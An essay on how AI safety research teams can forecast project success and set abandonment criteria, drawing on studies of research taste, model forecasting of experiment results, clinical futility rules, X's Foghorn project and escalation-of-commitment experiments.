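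The cleanest check used unpublished ideas. Researchers in an earlier project had carried out 35 new ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each, and in 33 cases either the idea or its baseline clearly won. The trained model picked the winner in 21 of these (63.6%). Someone guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. Even here, the descriptions of the ideas came from papers that the researchers wrote after they knew the results, so the wording could hint at the outcome.

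The researchers' score is the more worrying result for a team. Most of the researchers had published on the topic they judged, and the questions were about single methods, which should be easier to judge than whole research directions. However, they spent only nine minutes on each pair, and Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset.

### Agreeing with experienced researchers

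Tests of taste often use experienced researchers' opinions as the answer key. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues turned the most confident and clear-cut preferences from their TASTE study into a 92-pair test of whether AI models can judge safety proposals. They estimate that other experienced researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. A stricter calculation, using only the 50 pairs where the same second researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

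The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the preferences 60% of the time, and nearly all the others scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The comparison also favours the researchers, who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models worked alone.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question right. This is a tiny sample, but a team choosing between two approaches to one problem faces the same kind of choice. Baig and colleagues found that the models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question they were given, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on these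 pairs rose by 17 points.

A high score on such a test shows that a person or model can predict what experienced researchers prefer, but those researchers may be wrong. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study agreed with the majority view on their topic 75% of the time, yet the majority was right on less than half of the pairs. Each expert's own vote was one of the five that decided the majority, so they would have agreed with it 69% of the time even if all five had tossed coins.

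The difference matters most in a group that shares one outlook. Suppose every member learned from the same mentor that a certain method will fail on larger models. They will agree about every proposal that uses it, and all be wrong if the method works. In TASTE, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Disagreements about facts are useful because an experiment can often settle them, but a like-minded team will have fewer of them and may never think to run the experiment. Practising by predicting a mentor's or colleague's opinion won't reveal a shared mistake either, so a closed team should spend more of its practice on questions that experimental results can settle.

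MATS, a fellowship that places new AI safety researchers with mentors, tests applicants' research taste by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 applicants for its summer 2026 programme with whether a mentor put them on a ranked list of candidates. The test had an AUC of 0.634, where 0.5 is chance. A composite score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills had an AUC of 0.624.

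| Result on the taste test | Applicants | Share that a mentor ranked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |

The remaining 24 applicants had misused AI tools. MATS concludes that the test adds no dramatic value beyond the composite score. But the two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, so they seem to measure different things. If both are roughly normally distributed, combining them should give an AUC of about 0.68, a worthwhile improvement over either score alone.

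The test was optional, and applicants who took it had higher composite scores on average, so the result may not hold for all applicants. MATS also writes that mentors were not swayed by the high scores of applicants who had cheated. If mentors saw the scores, the scores partly influenced the rankings they were used to predict. A mentor's ranking is also an opinion, so MATS would need to follow the fellows for several years to learn whether those who did well on the test chose better projects.

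### A language model as a second forecaster

A team that can't consult outsiders could ask a language model for a second forecast. Models without training for this task did poorly when Wen and colleagues tested them in 2025, but newer models are much better at predicting small experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to machine learning programs on eight tasks and carried the changes out. Five models then predicted the results of 269 of them. The best, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions and the actual results had an R² of 0.49, meaning that they shared about half of their variation. If predictions and results follow a simple normal distribution, picking the idea that Opus 5.5 rated highest would give about 70% of the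 gain from picking the best one.

These questions were easier than the ones a research team usually faces. Half the ideas came from asking a model for a change that would make the score worse, whereas a team's proposals are all meant to work. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on the toxic comment classification task and 0.39 on the dog breed identification task.

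Bansal and colleagues report that all the models underestimated large changes, but a team shouldn't respond by inflating a model's predictions. The calculation starts from changes that turned out to be large and looks back at the predictions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks too cautious that way, because part of every large change is something nobody could have foreseen. A team has to reason from the prediction to the outcome, and that slope is R² divided by the slope in the paper:

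0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 10 points, the actual improvement averaged about 8. For the other four models, the average was between 6 and 7. The team should scale down a model's predictions, as it should its own.

Models also do well at choosing experiments one after another. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and 24 human experts design experiments on eight AI research tasks, while the same coding model carried out everyone's instructions. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results in less computing time; the expert used about 2.3 times as much (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). They chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, so the finding supports asking a model which experiment to run next, but it doesn't show that the model can tell whether a research direction will matter in three years. TASTE comes closer to testing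 that, and the models it tested, which didn't include Opus 5.5, did badly.

A second forecaster can be useful even if it is less accurate than the team. As with members' forecasts, averaging helps more when the forecasts differ more. With two forecasters, the Brier score of the average forecast is lower, and so better, than the average of their two scores by a quarter of the mean squared difference between their forecasts. Suppose the team scores 0.22 and the model 0.25. The average forecast beats the team's own if the mean squared difference is more than 0.06, a typical difference of about 24 percentage points. Averaging with a model that is slightly worse than the team and nearly always agrees with it would make the team's forecasts worse. The team can calculate whether averaging helps from its log after a few dozen experiments, and should keep the model's forecasts out of its decisions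 until then.

It is hard to know in advance whether the model's judgment will differ from the team's in useful ways. The model was trained on the same literature the team has read, so it may share the field's mistakes. It also has only the team's description of the project. The models in TASTE gave too much weight to the question they were given, and a model will probably judge a team's proposal by how well it answers the team's question, even if the question is the mistake. Giving the model examples of the team's past preferences may make this worse. When Baig and colleagues gave models researchers' earlier ratings, the models often just noted which techniques each researcher liked. But Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas, so a team can probably use the same model to propose a small experiment and to forecast its result.

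The most useful information a closed team can give a model is knowledge from its past experiments, which is also what the team most wants to keep private. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested predictions against more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Knowledge drawn from past experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. Adding this knowledge could improve the ranking more than switching to another model or having the model reason for longer. Opus 5.5 also predicted clearly better with the full code and data description than with the idea alone, so a team that leaves out these details should expect worse predictions.

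The company that runs a hosted model receives everything the team types, even if a contract forbids it to train on that text. If a safety team worries that its findings could speed up AI development, that company may be one of the developers it least wants to tell. The team could instead run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on its own machines. The two that Bansal and colleagues tested, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, were the least accurate of the five models. They predicted the direction of a change correctly 72% and 69% of the time, with an R² of only 0.18 and 0.13.

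A team can use a hosted model for experiments it would be willing to publish, and a local model with access to the team's records for the rest. The records may make up for some of the local model's weakness, though nobody seems to have tested this for safety research. The team can test it by giving the local model old experiments in date order, showing it only the earlier results, and scoring its predictions. There is little evidence that either kind of model forecasts well enough to be given much weight in choosing a research direction. A team may get more from asking a model for the strongest reasons a direction could fail, because members can check those reasons themselves.

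## How to set abandonment criteria in advance

A forecast doesn't commit a team to stopping when the odds get worse. A team can give its lie detector a 60% chance of working, lower that to 15% after a spring of poor results, and still carry on for another year because nobody had decided what probability was low enough to stop. An abandonment criterion is a condition for stopping that the team sets before the work starts. In *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel*, Hannun (2016) argues that this is the right time to set one, because the team has not yet put much money or emotion into the project and can think more clearly. She wrote this after closing her own project at X, Google's laboratory for ambitious technology.

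### The parts of a usable criterion

A criterion needs a state that someone can measure, a date or budget, an action, and a person who decides. For the lie detector, these might be:

| Part | Too vague | Usable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurable state | The detector isn't promising | The detector catches fewer than 60% of the lies in the unused test set |
| Date or budget | After a fair try | On 1 June or after eight researcher-months, whichever comes first |
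| Action | We will reconsider | Work stops, and both researchers move to the next project on the list |
| Decision-maker | The team | Amina, who doesn't work on the detector, reads the result and announces the decision |

If nobody has run the test by the deadline, the project should count as having failed it. Otherwise a team could put off abandoning a project by delaying the test. The criterion should also set a budget, because a team worried about the deadline may put more people on the project.

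Writing "we will reconsider" commits the team only to another meeting. Naming the next project makes members compare the detector with other work they could be doing, instead of with doing nothing. The project leader can present the evidence, but someone else should announce the decision, for the same reason that someone else should score the leader's forecasts. These steps help only if the team follows the criterion, and whether it does depends a lot on how it runs its milestone reviews.

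Drug companies use several criteria at once. *Improving the assessment of the probability of success* (Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes three for a drug entering its final trials. The drug must show a statistically significant benefit without a safety problem serious enough to end development, win approval, and have effects large enough for health systems to pay for it. A lie detector could similarly have one criterion for missed lies and another for false alarms. But each extra criterion gives a good project another chance to fail through bad luck. If a good project passes each of three independent criteria 90% of the time, it passes all three only 73% of the time.

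The decision-maker should also record which condition ended the project. Companies often say they dropped a drug for "strategic reasons", and Hampson and colleagues suspect this can be a coded way of saying it didn't work well enough or wasn't safe.

### Finding candidates with a premortem

To find out what it should measure, a team can hold a premortem. Before the project starts, members imagine that it has failed and list the reasons. Each member should write a list alone first, as with forecasts. For the lie detector, the lists might include:

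- The detector responds to the topic of a statement and not to whether it is a lie.
- It works on a small model but not on a large one.
- It gives so many false alarms that nobody would use it.
- The colleague who understands the data leaves.

The team then asks what early observation would reveal each problem. It could check the first problem in a week by testing the detector on topics missing from its training data, and agree to stop if accuracy there is close to chance. The last problem doesn't lead to a criterion, but it is a good reason for a second person to learn the data.

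There is little evidence that premortems make projects turn out better. Experiments have mostly counted the reasons people give or measured how confident they feel, and a longer list of reasons isn't necessarily more accurate. In Buehler and colleagues' studies, imagining the worst did little to make individual forecasts more accurate, while connecting a prediction with past experience removed the optimism. A team should therefore probably check the causes of failure it imagines against the reasons its last few projects failed.

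A premortem does at least make people write down worries, which Open Philanthropy's staff seldom did in their forecasts.

### Testing the likeliest failure first

Once a team has listed what could go wrong, it has to decide which risks to test first. People tend to begin with the easy parts because progress there is quick. If a hard part then turns out to be impossible, the work on the easy parts was mostly wasted.

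Suppose the lie detector has two parts, and the project fails if either one fails. In part A, the team finds out whether a model's internal activity differs when it lies. This takes one month and has a 50% chance of failing. In part B, the team builds software that can run the detector on every answer. This takes four months and has a 20% chance of failing. If the team learns whether a part works only at the end of it, the average time spent is:

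A first: 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 months

B first: 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 months

A successful project takes five months in either order, so the whole saving comes from projects that fail. In general, if part A fails with probability f(A) and takes time t(A), and likewise for B, A should come first when:

t(A) + (1 − f(A)) × t(B) < t(B) + (1 − f(B)) × t(A)

This simplifies to:

f(A) / t(A) > f(B) / t(B)

The team should therefore start with the part that has the highest chance of failure per unit of time. In the example, this is A, at 0.5 a month compared with 0.05 for B. The same comparison works for any number of parts, as long as they fail independently and the team can do them in any order.

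Hannun describes a similar habit at X, where teams work on the riskiest part first. The two rules can disagree when the riskiest part is slow. If one part has a 60% chance of failing but takes a year, and another has a 20% chance but takes a month, the team should do the short one first. The work then takes 10.6 months on average, compared with 12.4 in the other order.

Teams can also look for a quicker version of a slow test. Reading 200 examples by hand takes a day and may show that a dataset's labels are unusable before anyone spends six weeks preparing the full dataset.

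### A milestone as a test with two errors

A criterion can stop a project that would have succeeded, or let through one that will fail. Suppose that 20% of a team's projects would succeed if it finished them. Good projects pass the milestone 90% of the time, and bad ones pass it 30% of the time. Out of 100 projects, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would succeed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
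| Would not succeed | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Passing raises a project's chance of success from 20% to 18/42 = 43%, and failing lowers it to 2/58 = 3%. The team stops 58 projects, including two that would have succeeded. Most projects that pass will still fail later, so a pass doesn't prove that the team chose well.

Whether 3% is low enough to stop depends on what it would cost to finish and what success is worth. The team should continue if:

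p × V > C, or equivalently p > C / V

Here p is the current chance of success, V is the value of success, and C is the remaining cost. Hampson and colleagues give nearly the same formula for the expected value of a drug programme, which is the probability of success times the rewards, minus the costs. The formula leaves out time already spent because the team can't get it back.

It helps to measure the value of success and the work remaining in the same unit. If finishing takes four researcher-months, and success is worth as much as the team would normally produce in 20, the threshold for continuing is a 4/20 = 20% chance of success. The team should continue if it passes the milestone and stop if it fails. If success were worth 150 researcher-months, the threshold would be 2.7%, and the team should continue even if it fails the milestone. If success were worth only 8, the threshold would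 be 50%, and the team should stop even if it passes. In these last two cases, running the test would waste the team's time because the result wouldn't change the decision.

The team can use the same numbers to work out how much a milestone is worth. If it finished all 100 projects, it would spend 400 researcher-months and produce 20 successes worth 400, so it would gain nothing over its normal work. If it finished only the 42 that pass, it would spend 168 and produce 18 successes worth 360, a gain of 192. The milestone is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than about 1.9 researcher-months for each of the 100 projects.

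A team won't know its error rates this precisely, but it can check whether different rates would change its decision. If bad projects passed 50% of the time instead of 30%, the chance of success would be 31% after a pass and 5% after a failure. With a threshold of 20%, the team would make the same decisions.

### Where to put the pass mark

A higher pass mark stops more bad projects but also more good ones. If π is the share of projects that would succeed, the rule p × V > C means that the team should continue after a given result when:

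P(result if good) / P(result if bad) > ((1 − π) / π) × (C / (V − C))

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is (0.8 / 0.2) × (4 / 16) = 1, so the pass mark should be the result that good and bad projects are equally likely to get. Suppose good lie detectors catch 75% of lies on average in a first test and bad ones catch 60%, and the results in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The pass mark should then be halfway between the two averages, at 67.5%.

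If success were worth 100 researcher-months instead of 20, the right-hand side would fall to about 0.17 and the pass mark to about 56%. A team should therefore be more lenient with projects that would be more valuable if they succeeded. Members who love a project can exploit this by overstating its value, so the team should agree on the value before it sees any results and shrink that estimate towards the average, as it would any other.

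Making a test better at separating good projects from bad ones often helps more than choosing a better pass mark. In the example, if 15% of bad projects passed instead of 30%, the chance that a passing project succeeds would rise from 43% to 60%. If all good projects passed instead of 90%, that chance would rise only to 45%.

Scannell and colleagues find the same pattern in drug research, where good candidates are rare. Raising the correlation between a test's scores and the drugs' actual usefulness from 0.5 to 0.6 can often improve a company's chance of picking a useful drug more than testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes more than testing a hundred times as many. They report that researchers around 1930 had more success finding antibacterial drugs by testing a few hundred compounds on infected animals than companies had around 2000 by screening about ten million compounds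 against isolated bacterial targets.

A test can also be valid for some cases and not for others. Scannell and colleagues explain that for decades, researchers screened cancer drugs in short experiments on fast-growing cells. The drugs they found worked well against some rare, fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but did little for most patients with other cancers. Similarly, if the test set for a lie detector's milestone contains only lies that researchers told a model to produce, the detector could pass and still miss lies the model tells without being instructed to. The team should specify in the criterion which kinds of lies the test covers, so that nobody later treats a pass as evidence about other kinds.

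### Futility rules in clinical trials

Some clinical trials have a formal abandonment criterion called a futility rule, which ends the trial early if the results so far make success unlikely. An independent committee usually reviews these results without showing them to the investigators, so the people who believe in the treatment don't interpret them.

The committee has to make an assumption about the patients still to come, and the answer depends heavily on that assumption. For example, a trial might have a 90% chance of reaching statistical significance if the treatment works as well as its developers hope. In that case, the treatment should be ahead by about 2.3 standard errors halfway through (a standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance), but it is ahead by only 0.5.

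| Assumption about the true effect | Chance of a significant result at the end |
| --- | --- |
| It is as large as the developers hoped | 51% |
| It is exactly as large as it looks so far | 4% |
| It is uncertain, and only the results so far are evidence about it | 11% |

If the rule is to stop when the chance falls below 20%, the committee would continue under the first assumption and stop under the other two. Hampson and colleagues also average over the uncertainty about the true effect, as in the last row, but they add evidence from the success rates of similar drugs.

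A research team may say that its detector has reached only 62% so far but the next version will reach 80%, as planned. The team may be right, but it is ignoring what it has just learned. If a criterion depends on the chance of eventual success, the team should write down how it will calculate that chance. The calculation could start from how much earlier projects improved between their first and final versions.

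Good early results can also mislead. Hampson and colleagues show that a mid-stage trial that reaches statistical significance tends to overstate the treatment's effect, especially if the trial was small and the drug has little benefit. Similarly, a detector that passes a test on only 50 lies will probably do a little worse on the next 500.

### Criteria for a whole direction

It's harder to write an abandonment criterion for a research direction than for a project, because people can blame each failure on how the work was done. When a lie detector fails, its supporters can say that the team looked at the wrong part of the network or used too little data. They may well be right, because there are often hundreds of ways to try an idea and a project tests only one.

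The criterion for abandoning a research direction should depend on the results of several projects. Suppose a team thinks there is a 60% chance that its central bet is true. If it is, each project has a 50% chance of success, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. The chance that the bet is true falls to 45% after one failure, 32% after two, 20% after three, and 12.5% after four. The team might agree at the start to abandon the direction if its first four projects all fail.

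This calculation assumes that the shared bet is the only link between the projects' failures. If all four used the same faulty dataset, the team has learned little more than it would from one failure. Before each project, members should agree on what counts as a fair attempt, such as how much data the project needs and which checks would show that the code works. If a project meets those conditions and fails, the team should count the failure against the bet.

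The team could also make the task easier than it will be in real use, by training the detector on labelled lies from the same model and the same topics as the test. If the detector still can't detect lies, better engineering probably won't make the idea work. Success would show little, because real users won't have those labels, but the team can run this test in the first month instead of waiting for four projects to fail.

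A direction can also lose its value without failing. The team could agree to stop if the leading developers move to a kind of system its method can't be applied to. Someone who doesn't work on the direction should decide whether this has happened, since everyone who does has a reason to say it hasn't.

### How X stopped making fuel from seawater

Foghorn, Hannun's project at X, had an unusually clear criterion. In the summer of 2013, one of her colleagues read a paper by Matthew Eisaman, a scientist at the research company PARC, on turning seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. Hannun volunteered to lead an investigation, and Eisaman took leave to join it. They wanted to know whether the fuel could compete with gasoline within five to ten years.

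The team based its abandonment criterion on the price drivers would pay in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia, which was about $8 for the equivalent of a gallon of gasoline. It set aside $3 for distribution, marketing, profit and similar items, which left $5 for production. If the team couldn't get production costs down to $5 within five years, it would stop.

About half of the team's work went into estimating costs. An engineer who had built cost models for oil refineries made sure the estimates included costs such as maintenance, labour and taxes, which the others might have missed. The team used experiments on its own prototype to estimate the cost of extracting carbon dioxide, and conversations with people in the industry to estimate the cost of hydrogen.

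The team did make fuel. Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change* reports that the team first expected it to cost $5 to $6 per gallon. After two years, the estimate was closer to $15, while the price of gasoline had dropped to about $3. Hannun ended the project. According to X's *The Foghorn Collection*, the company published the team's research in 2016 to help others looking for a carbon-neutral fuel.

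Hannun found it hard to stop even with a number to go by. She kept wondering whether a breakthrough was close, and writes that the decision to end a project almost always rests on probability rather than certainty. The five years weren't up, so she was acting on a forecast that the team would miss its target. That forecast was fairly easy to make with an estimate of $15, but it would have been much harder with an estimate of $6, and the criterion didn't include how sure the team had to be.

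Hannun made the decision herself, which is generally risky because a project's leader usually has the most to lose by stopping. She also thought X was the wrong place for the basic research the fuel still needed, which gave her another reason to stop. Her account appeared on X's own website, and nobody can know what another three years of work would have produced. The case shows that a criterion can help a leader stop a project, but not that X's criteria usually lead it to stop the right projects.

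Foghorn's team could also work backwards from the price of fuel to a target, because drivers can compare fuels by price. Few safety projects have this advantage. A team studying how models deceive people, for example, has to decide for itself how good a detector must be before anyone would use it.

### How strict criteria can discourage good work

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, gives a theoretical reason to tolerate early failure. In his model, a worker has two periods and can use either a familiar method or a new one. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one starts with a lower chance of success, q, but if it succeeds once, the worker will put its chance of succeeding again at 80%. By using the familiar method twice, the worker gets one success on average. If the worker tries the new method first, and goes back to the familiar one after a failure, the average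 is:

q + q × 0.8 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 1.3q

This is more than 1 whenever q is above about 38%. The worker should therefore try a new method that has, for example, a 40% chance of working, even though it will probably fail the first time. But a worker who would lose pay or a job after an early failure has a reason to stay with the familiar method. Manso concludes that the best way to encourage innovation is to tolerate or even reward early failure and to reward long-term success. He finds that threatening to stop the work has an "ambiguous" effect, because the threat discourages both slacking and exploring.

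In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso tested how the threat of early termination affects people's search for a better strategy. Participants in a laboratory experiment ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They started with a decent strategy from the previous manager, who had never tried the best location. Among participants paid only for profits in the last ten rounds, 80% found the best location. A second group had the same pay scheme, but the game would end after ten rounds if they had earned too little, and 45% found it. In a third group, which faced the same threat but knew they would receive a payment if the game ended early, 65% did.

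This is good evidence that a stopping rule can make people too cautious, at least in a game that lasts about an hour. However, Ederer and Manso deliberately set a threshold that participants could reach without exploring. The rule was based on early profits, so keeping the manager's old strategy was the safest way to pass.

A research team can write a criterion that people can meet only by exploring. For example, it could require the lie detector project to find out by 1 March whether a model's internal activity differs when it lies. If the answer is no, the project stops, but the researchers have done what the team asked. The team can also promise them a place on another project, much like the payment in the experiment. Hannun had something similar at X, where she moved on to a geothermal heating project after Foghorn (X, 2021).

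People may also avoid someone who is known to stop projects. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) notes that some founders won't take money from investors with this reputation, because the founders could soon be out of work. Members of a research team might similarly keep their boldest ideas to themselves or propose safer versions.

But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mainly argue that investors can afford bold projects because they can stop them. In their example, a company needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. Its expected value is $10 million, so an investor who had to pay for everything at the start would refuse. Now suppose an early experiment has a 10% chance of good news, which would raise the chance of success to 10%. Bad news would mean the company is certain to fail, so the investor would pay nothing more. After good news,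 investing the $11 million is worth 0.1 × $1,000 million − $11 million = $89 million on average. The investor could therefore spend up to 0.1 × $89 million = $8.9 million on the experiment and still expect to make money.

This works only if the investor actually stops after bad news. *Innovation Policies* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2012) concludes that investors who tolerate early failure will choose less radical projects, and that only investors who don't tolerate it can start the most radical ones. This result is theoretical, and some evidence seems to point the other way. Manso cites a study in which companies were more innovative if their investors tolerated failure. But that study covers only companies that had received money, so it can't show which ideas tolerant investors turned down.

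The two arguments are compatible if the team treats the project and the person differently. It can stop bold projects quickly, which lets it start more of them, while making sure that nobody's position suffers because their project stopped. A small team may find this difficult if it has few projects to offer.

Abandoning a direction has another drawback if the researchers then move to an unfamiliar field. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) finds that, across fields and career stages, new work tends to have less impact the further researchers move from their previous work. According to Nature Asia, the data include 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. After a large change, papers were harder to publish, received fewer citations, and were less likely to be among the most cited 5%. Research on COVID-19 generally had more impact than other work, but scientists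 who came to it from distant fields still had less impact than those from nearby ones.

These results don't show that the researchers should have stayed where they were. Some may have moved because their old work was going badly, and it might have gone worse if they had continued. Still, a newcomer has to learn methods that others in the field already know, and a closed team will too.

The team can lower its threshold to account for the productivity it would lose by switching fields. The earlier threshold of 20% assumed that the four researcher-months would be worth their usual amount on another project. If the researchers would be only 70% as productive in a new field, those months are worth 2.8 units instead of 4, and the threshold falls to 2.8/20 = 14%. The team would then continue a project with a 17% chance of success, but still drop one with a 3% chance. The threshold stays at 20% when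 the next project uses the same skills, as it usually will when a team drops one project but stays in the same research direction.

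## Milestone reviews and whether teams keep to their criteria

A threshold only matters if somebody compares it with the evidence and acts on the result. Teams usually do this at a milestone review, where many of the participants chose the project and have spent months on it. Experiments with managers suggest that such people tend to continue a failing project, even when they have written their own rule for stopping.

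### A review, step by step

Suppose the lie detector project has a review on 1 March. In January the team gave the detector a 60% chance of catching at least 80% of the lies in an unused test set by 1 June, and agreed to stop if it caught fewer than 60% of them. The detector now catches 58% of the lies in a practice set, and finishing the work would take another four researcher-months.

1. Two days before the meeting, a colleague who doesn't work on the detector sends everyone the original forecasts and criteria, copied from the log, with the latest results. Nobody has to remember what the team expected.
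2. Each of the ten members privately enters a new probability for the same outcome. The two researchers on the project say 70% and 60%, and the other eight average 35%.
3. At the meeting, the colleague shows the old and new numbers side by side, and the two groups discuss the gap. It turns out that the researchers are counting on an improvement they plan to make in April.
4. Before anyone defends the project, Ruth makes the case for stopping, which she agreed to prepare a week earlier. She points out that the detector does barely better than chance on topics missing from its training data.
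5. Amina decides whether to continue, change or stop the project. Success would be worth 20 researcher-months, so the project needs at least a 20% chance. At 35% it can continue, but she moves the full test on new topics from May to the next two weeks.
6. The colleague records the decision. If the team changes a criterion, the log keeps the old wording, the new wording, the reason, and the results that the person who asked for the change had already seen.

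The last step matters because people usually have a good reason for changing a criterion. The project leader might want to stop counting false statements as lies when the model made them by mistake. That is sensible, but it raises the detector's score on the practice set from 58% to 63%, which is above the pass mark. The team can accept the new definition and report the June result under both the old and new ones, so that everyone can see whether the detector passed only because of the change.

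If people see the old forecasts before they make new ones, they may stay close to the old numbers. A team whose forecasts hardly change between reviews could collect the new forecasts before showing the old ones.

How often a team should review a project depends on how quickly projects go wrong. If a project becomes hopeless at a random time and the team notices at the next review, it wastes half the interval between reviews on average. With two researchers on the project, that is three researcher-months with quarterly reviews and one with monthly reviews. A review that takes ten people two hours each uses about an eighth of a researcher-month, so holding six reviews in half a year instead of two adds half a researcher-month. Monthly reviews are therefore worthwhile if more than a quarter of projects become hopeless during that half-year. However, a month of work often produces little new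 evidence, and each extra review is another chance to stop a good project after a few bad weeks.

### What a falling forecast can reveal

Repeated forecasts can give a team early warning of trouble, before a project reaches its deadline. The repeated forecasts that Souder collected at Monsanto predicted how some types of project would end, and they gave a more valid early warning than several common measures of project status. This is plausible because a status measure mostly describes work already done, while a forecast can reflect a problem that someone has noticed but hasn't run into yet.

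The direction of the changes also contains information about the team's judgment. If a forecaster is using all the available evidence, then on average the next forecast should equal the current one:

Expected value of the next forecast = current forecast

Someone who forecasts 60% today might expect to say 80% after good news and 40% after bad news, with equal chances of each. But someone who already expects to say 50% next month should say 50% today. If a team's forecast falls from 60% to 50%, 40% and then 30%, the team may therefore have been reacting too slowly to the same bad news. The project may also have had three separate setbacks, and a single project isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

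A team can look for bias in its first forecasts by comparing them with its forecasts at the first review across several projects. Suppose the first forecasts for ten projects give an average 65% chance of success, and the forecasts at the first review average 55%. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, their average has a standard error of 15 / √10 ≈ 4.7 points. The 10-point fall is about two standard errors, which is fair evidence that the first forecasts were too high. Final outcomes are much noisier, because a project with a 60% chance of success ends at either 0 or 100%, a standard deviation of about 49 points. The team would therefore need roughly ten times as many finished projects to measure the same bias as precisely.

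This gives a small team some feedback on its initial optimism within months. But if members are still too hopeful at the first review, the fall in their forecasts will understate their original error. The projects also need to be reasonably independent, or one piece of bad news will lower all ten forecasts at once. Because a project leader may keep a forecast high to hold on to staff, the team should look separately at the forecasts of people outside the project.

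### Why people carry on

*The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action* (Brockner, 1992) reviews evidence that people escalate their commitment at least partly because they are unwilling to admit that they spent their earlier resources in vain. Psychologists call this self-justification.

In the best-known experiment on escalation, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive who divides a company's research money. Some made the first investment themselves, while others learned that someone else had made it. They were then told that the investment was doing well or badly, and decided how much more to put into it. Students who heard bad news tended to put in more than those who heard good news, and the difference was greater among those who had made the first investment themselves.

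The students didn't have enough information to work out which investment was better, so either choice was defensible. The experiment therefore shows that responsibility for a decision affects what people do next, but not that the students wasted the money. A project leader who wants to continue after a poor result may also know something the reviewers don't.

Besides self-justification, closeness to completion may also lead people to continue a project. Five later experiments varied how much money people had already spent and how close the project was to completion. People were much more willing to continue when the project was nearly complete, while the money already spent had almost no effect. This is partly sensible, since a nearly complete project usually costs less to finish. But a project that is "90% done" can still need a lot of work if the last part is the hardest. A review should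 therefore state the remaining work in researcher-months instead of as a percentage.

Ambitious projects may be especially hard to stop. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone had managers decide at each stage whether to continue developing a hypothetical product. Given the same poor forecasts, managers were more likely to continue if the product was innovative than if it was a small improvement. Schmidt and Calantone suspected that excitement about a new kind of product makes managers reluctant to give it up. A safety team that thinks its approach could transform the field should expect to feel the same reluctance.

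Records from real companies are consistent with escalation but can't prove it. Meadows and Marquis found that unsuccessful industrial projects cost more than successful ones on average and exceeded their estimates by more. Managers may have kept funding projects that were already failing. But difficult projects are also more likely to overrun and to fail, which would produce the same pattern even if managers always stopped at the right time.

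### Which remedies worked in experiments

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to make decision-makers more responsive to evidence about a losing project. The three that worked best were making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets in advance and changing course if the project missed them, and judging people on how they made the decision rather than how it turned out.

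Minimum targets are very similar to abandonment criteria, so this result supports writing such criteria. However, later experiments found that it matters a great deal who writes them. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) studied senior executives deciding whether to withdraw a failing product, and tested five ways to reduce their strong bias towards continuing.

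The two best remedies were bringing in a new decision-maker when it was time to decide, which worked slightly better, and having executives commit to a stopping rule that already existed. Giving executives better information about the product, or having them commit at the launch to a stopping rule of their own, didn't help much. No remedy removed the bias completely.

The two papers disagree about rules that people set for themselves, perhaps because executives who write their own rule feel entitled to reinterpret it. They may also choose a lenient threshold. A team can deal with both problems by having a member outside the project set the threshold, after the project leader has explained what the detector needs to do. The project leader can object before the work starts, but not after seeing the results.

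Better information failed to help, so a team can't count on more careful records to solve the problem. Reviewers can see from a forecast log and clear results where the project stands, but these records don't make the person who started it any more willing to stop. The team still has to choose who decides whether the project continues.

Dunegan and two co-authors tested advice from earlier escalation research in a working organisation, because most of the support for that advice came from students in controlled settings. They found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who hadn't made the first one. Field data on banks also linked changes of top managers to lower commitment to failing courses of action. But a bank may replace its managers because it has already decided to change course, so the new managers may not be the cause.

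The advice may also depend on how a project works. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (2016), which *Stage-Gate Escalation* cites, Boulding, Staelin and another colleague reported "counterintuitive" results for investments that managers can expand or abandon as they learn more. Research projects with milestone reviews are investments of this kind, so a team shouldn't assume that a new decision-maker will always choose better.

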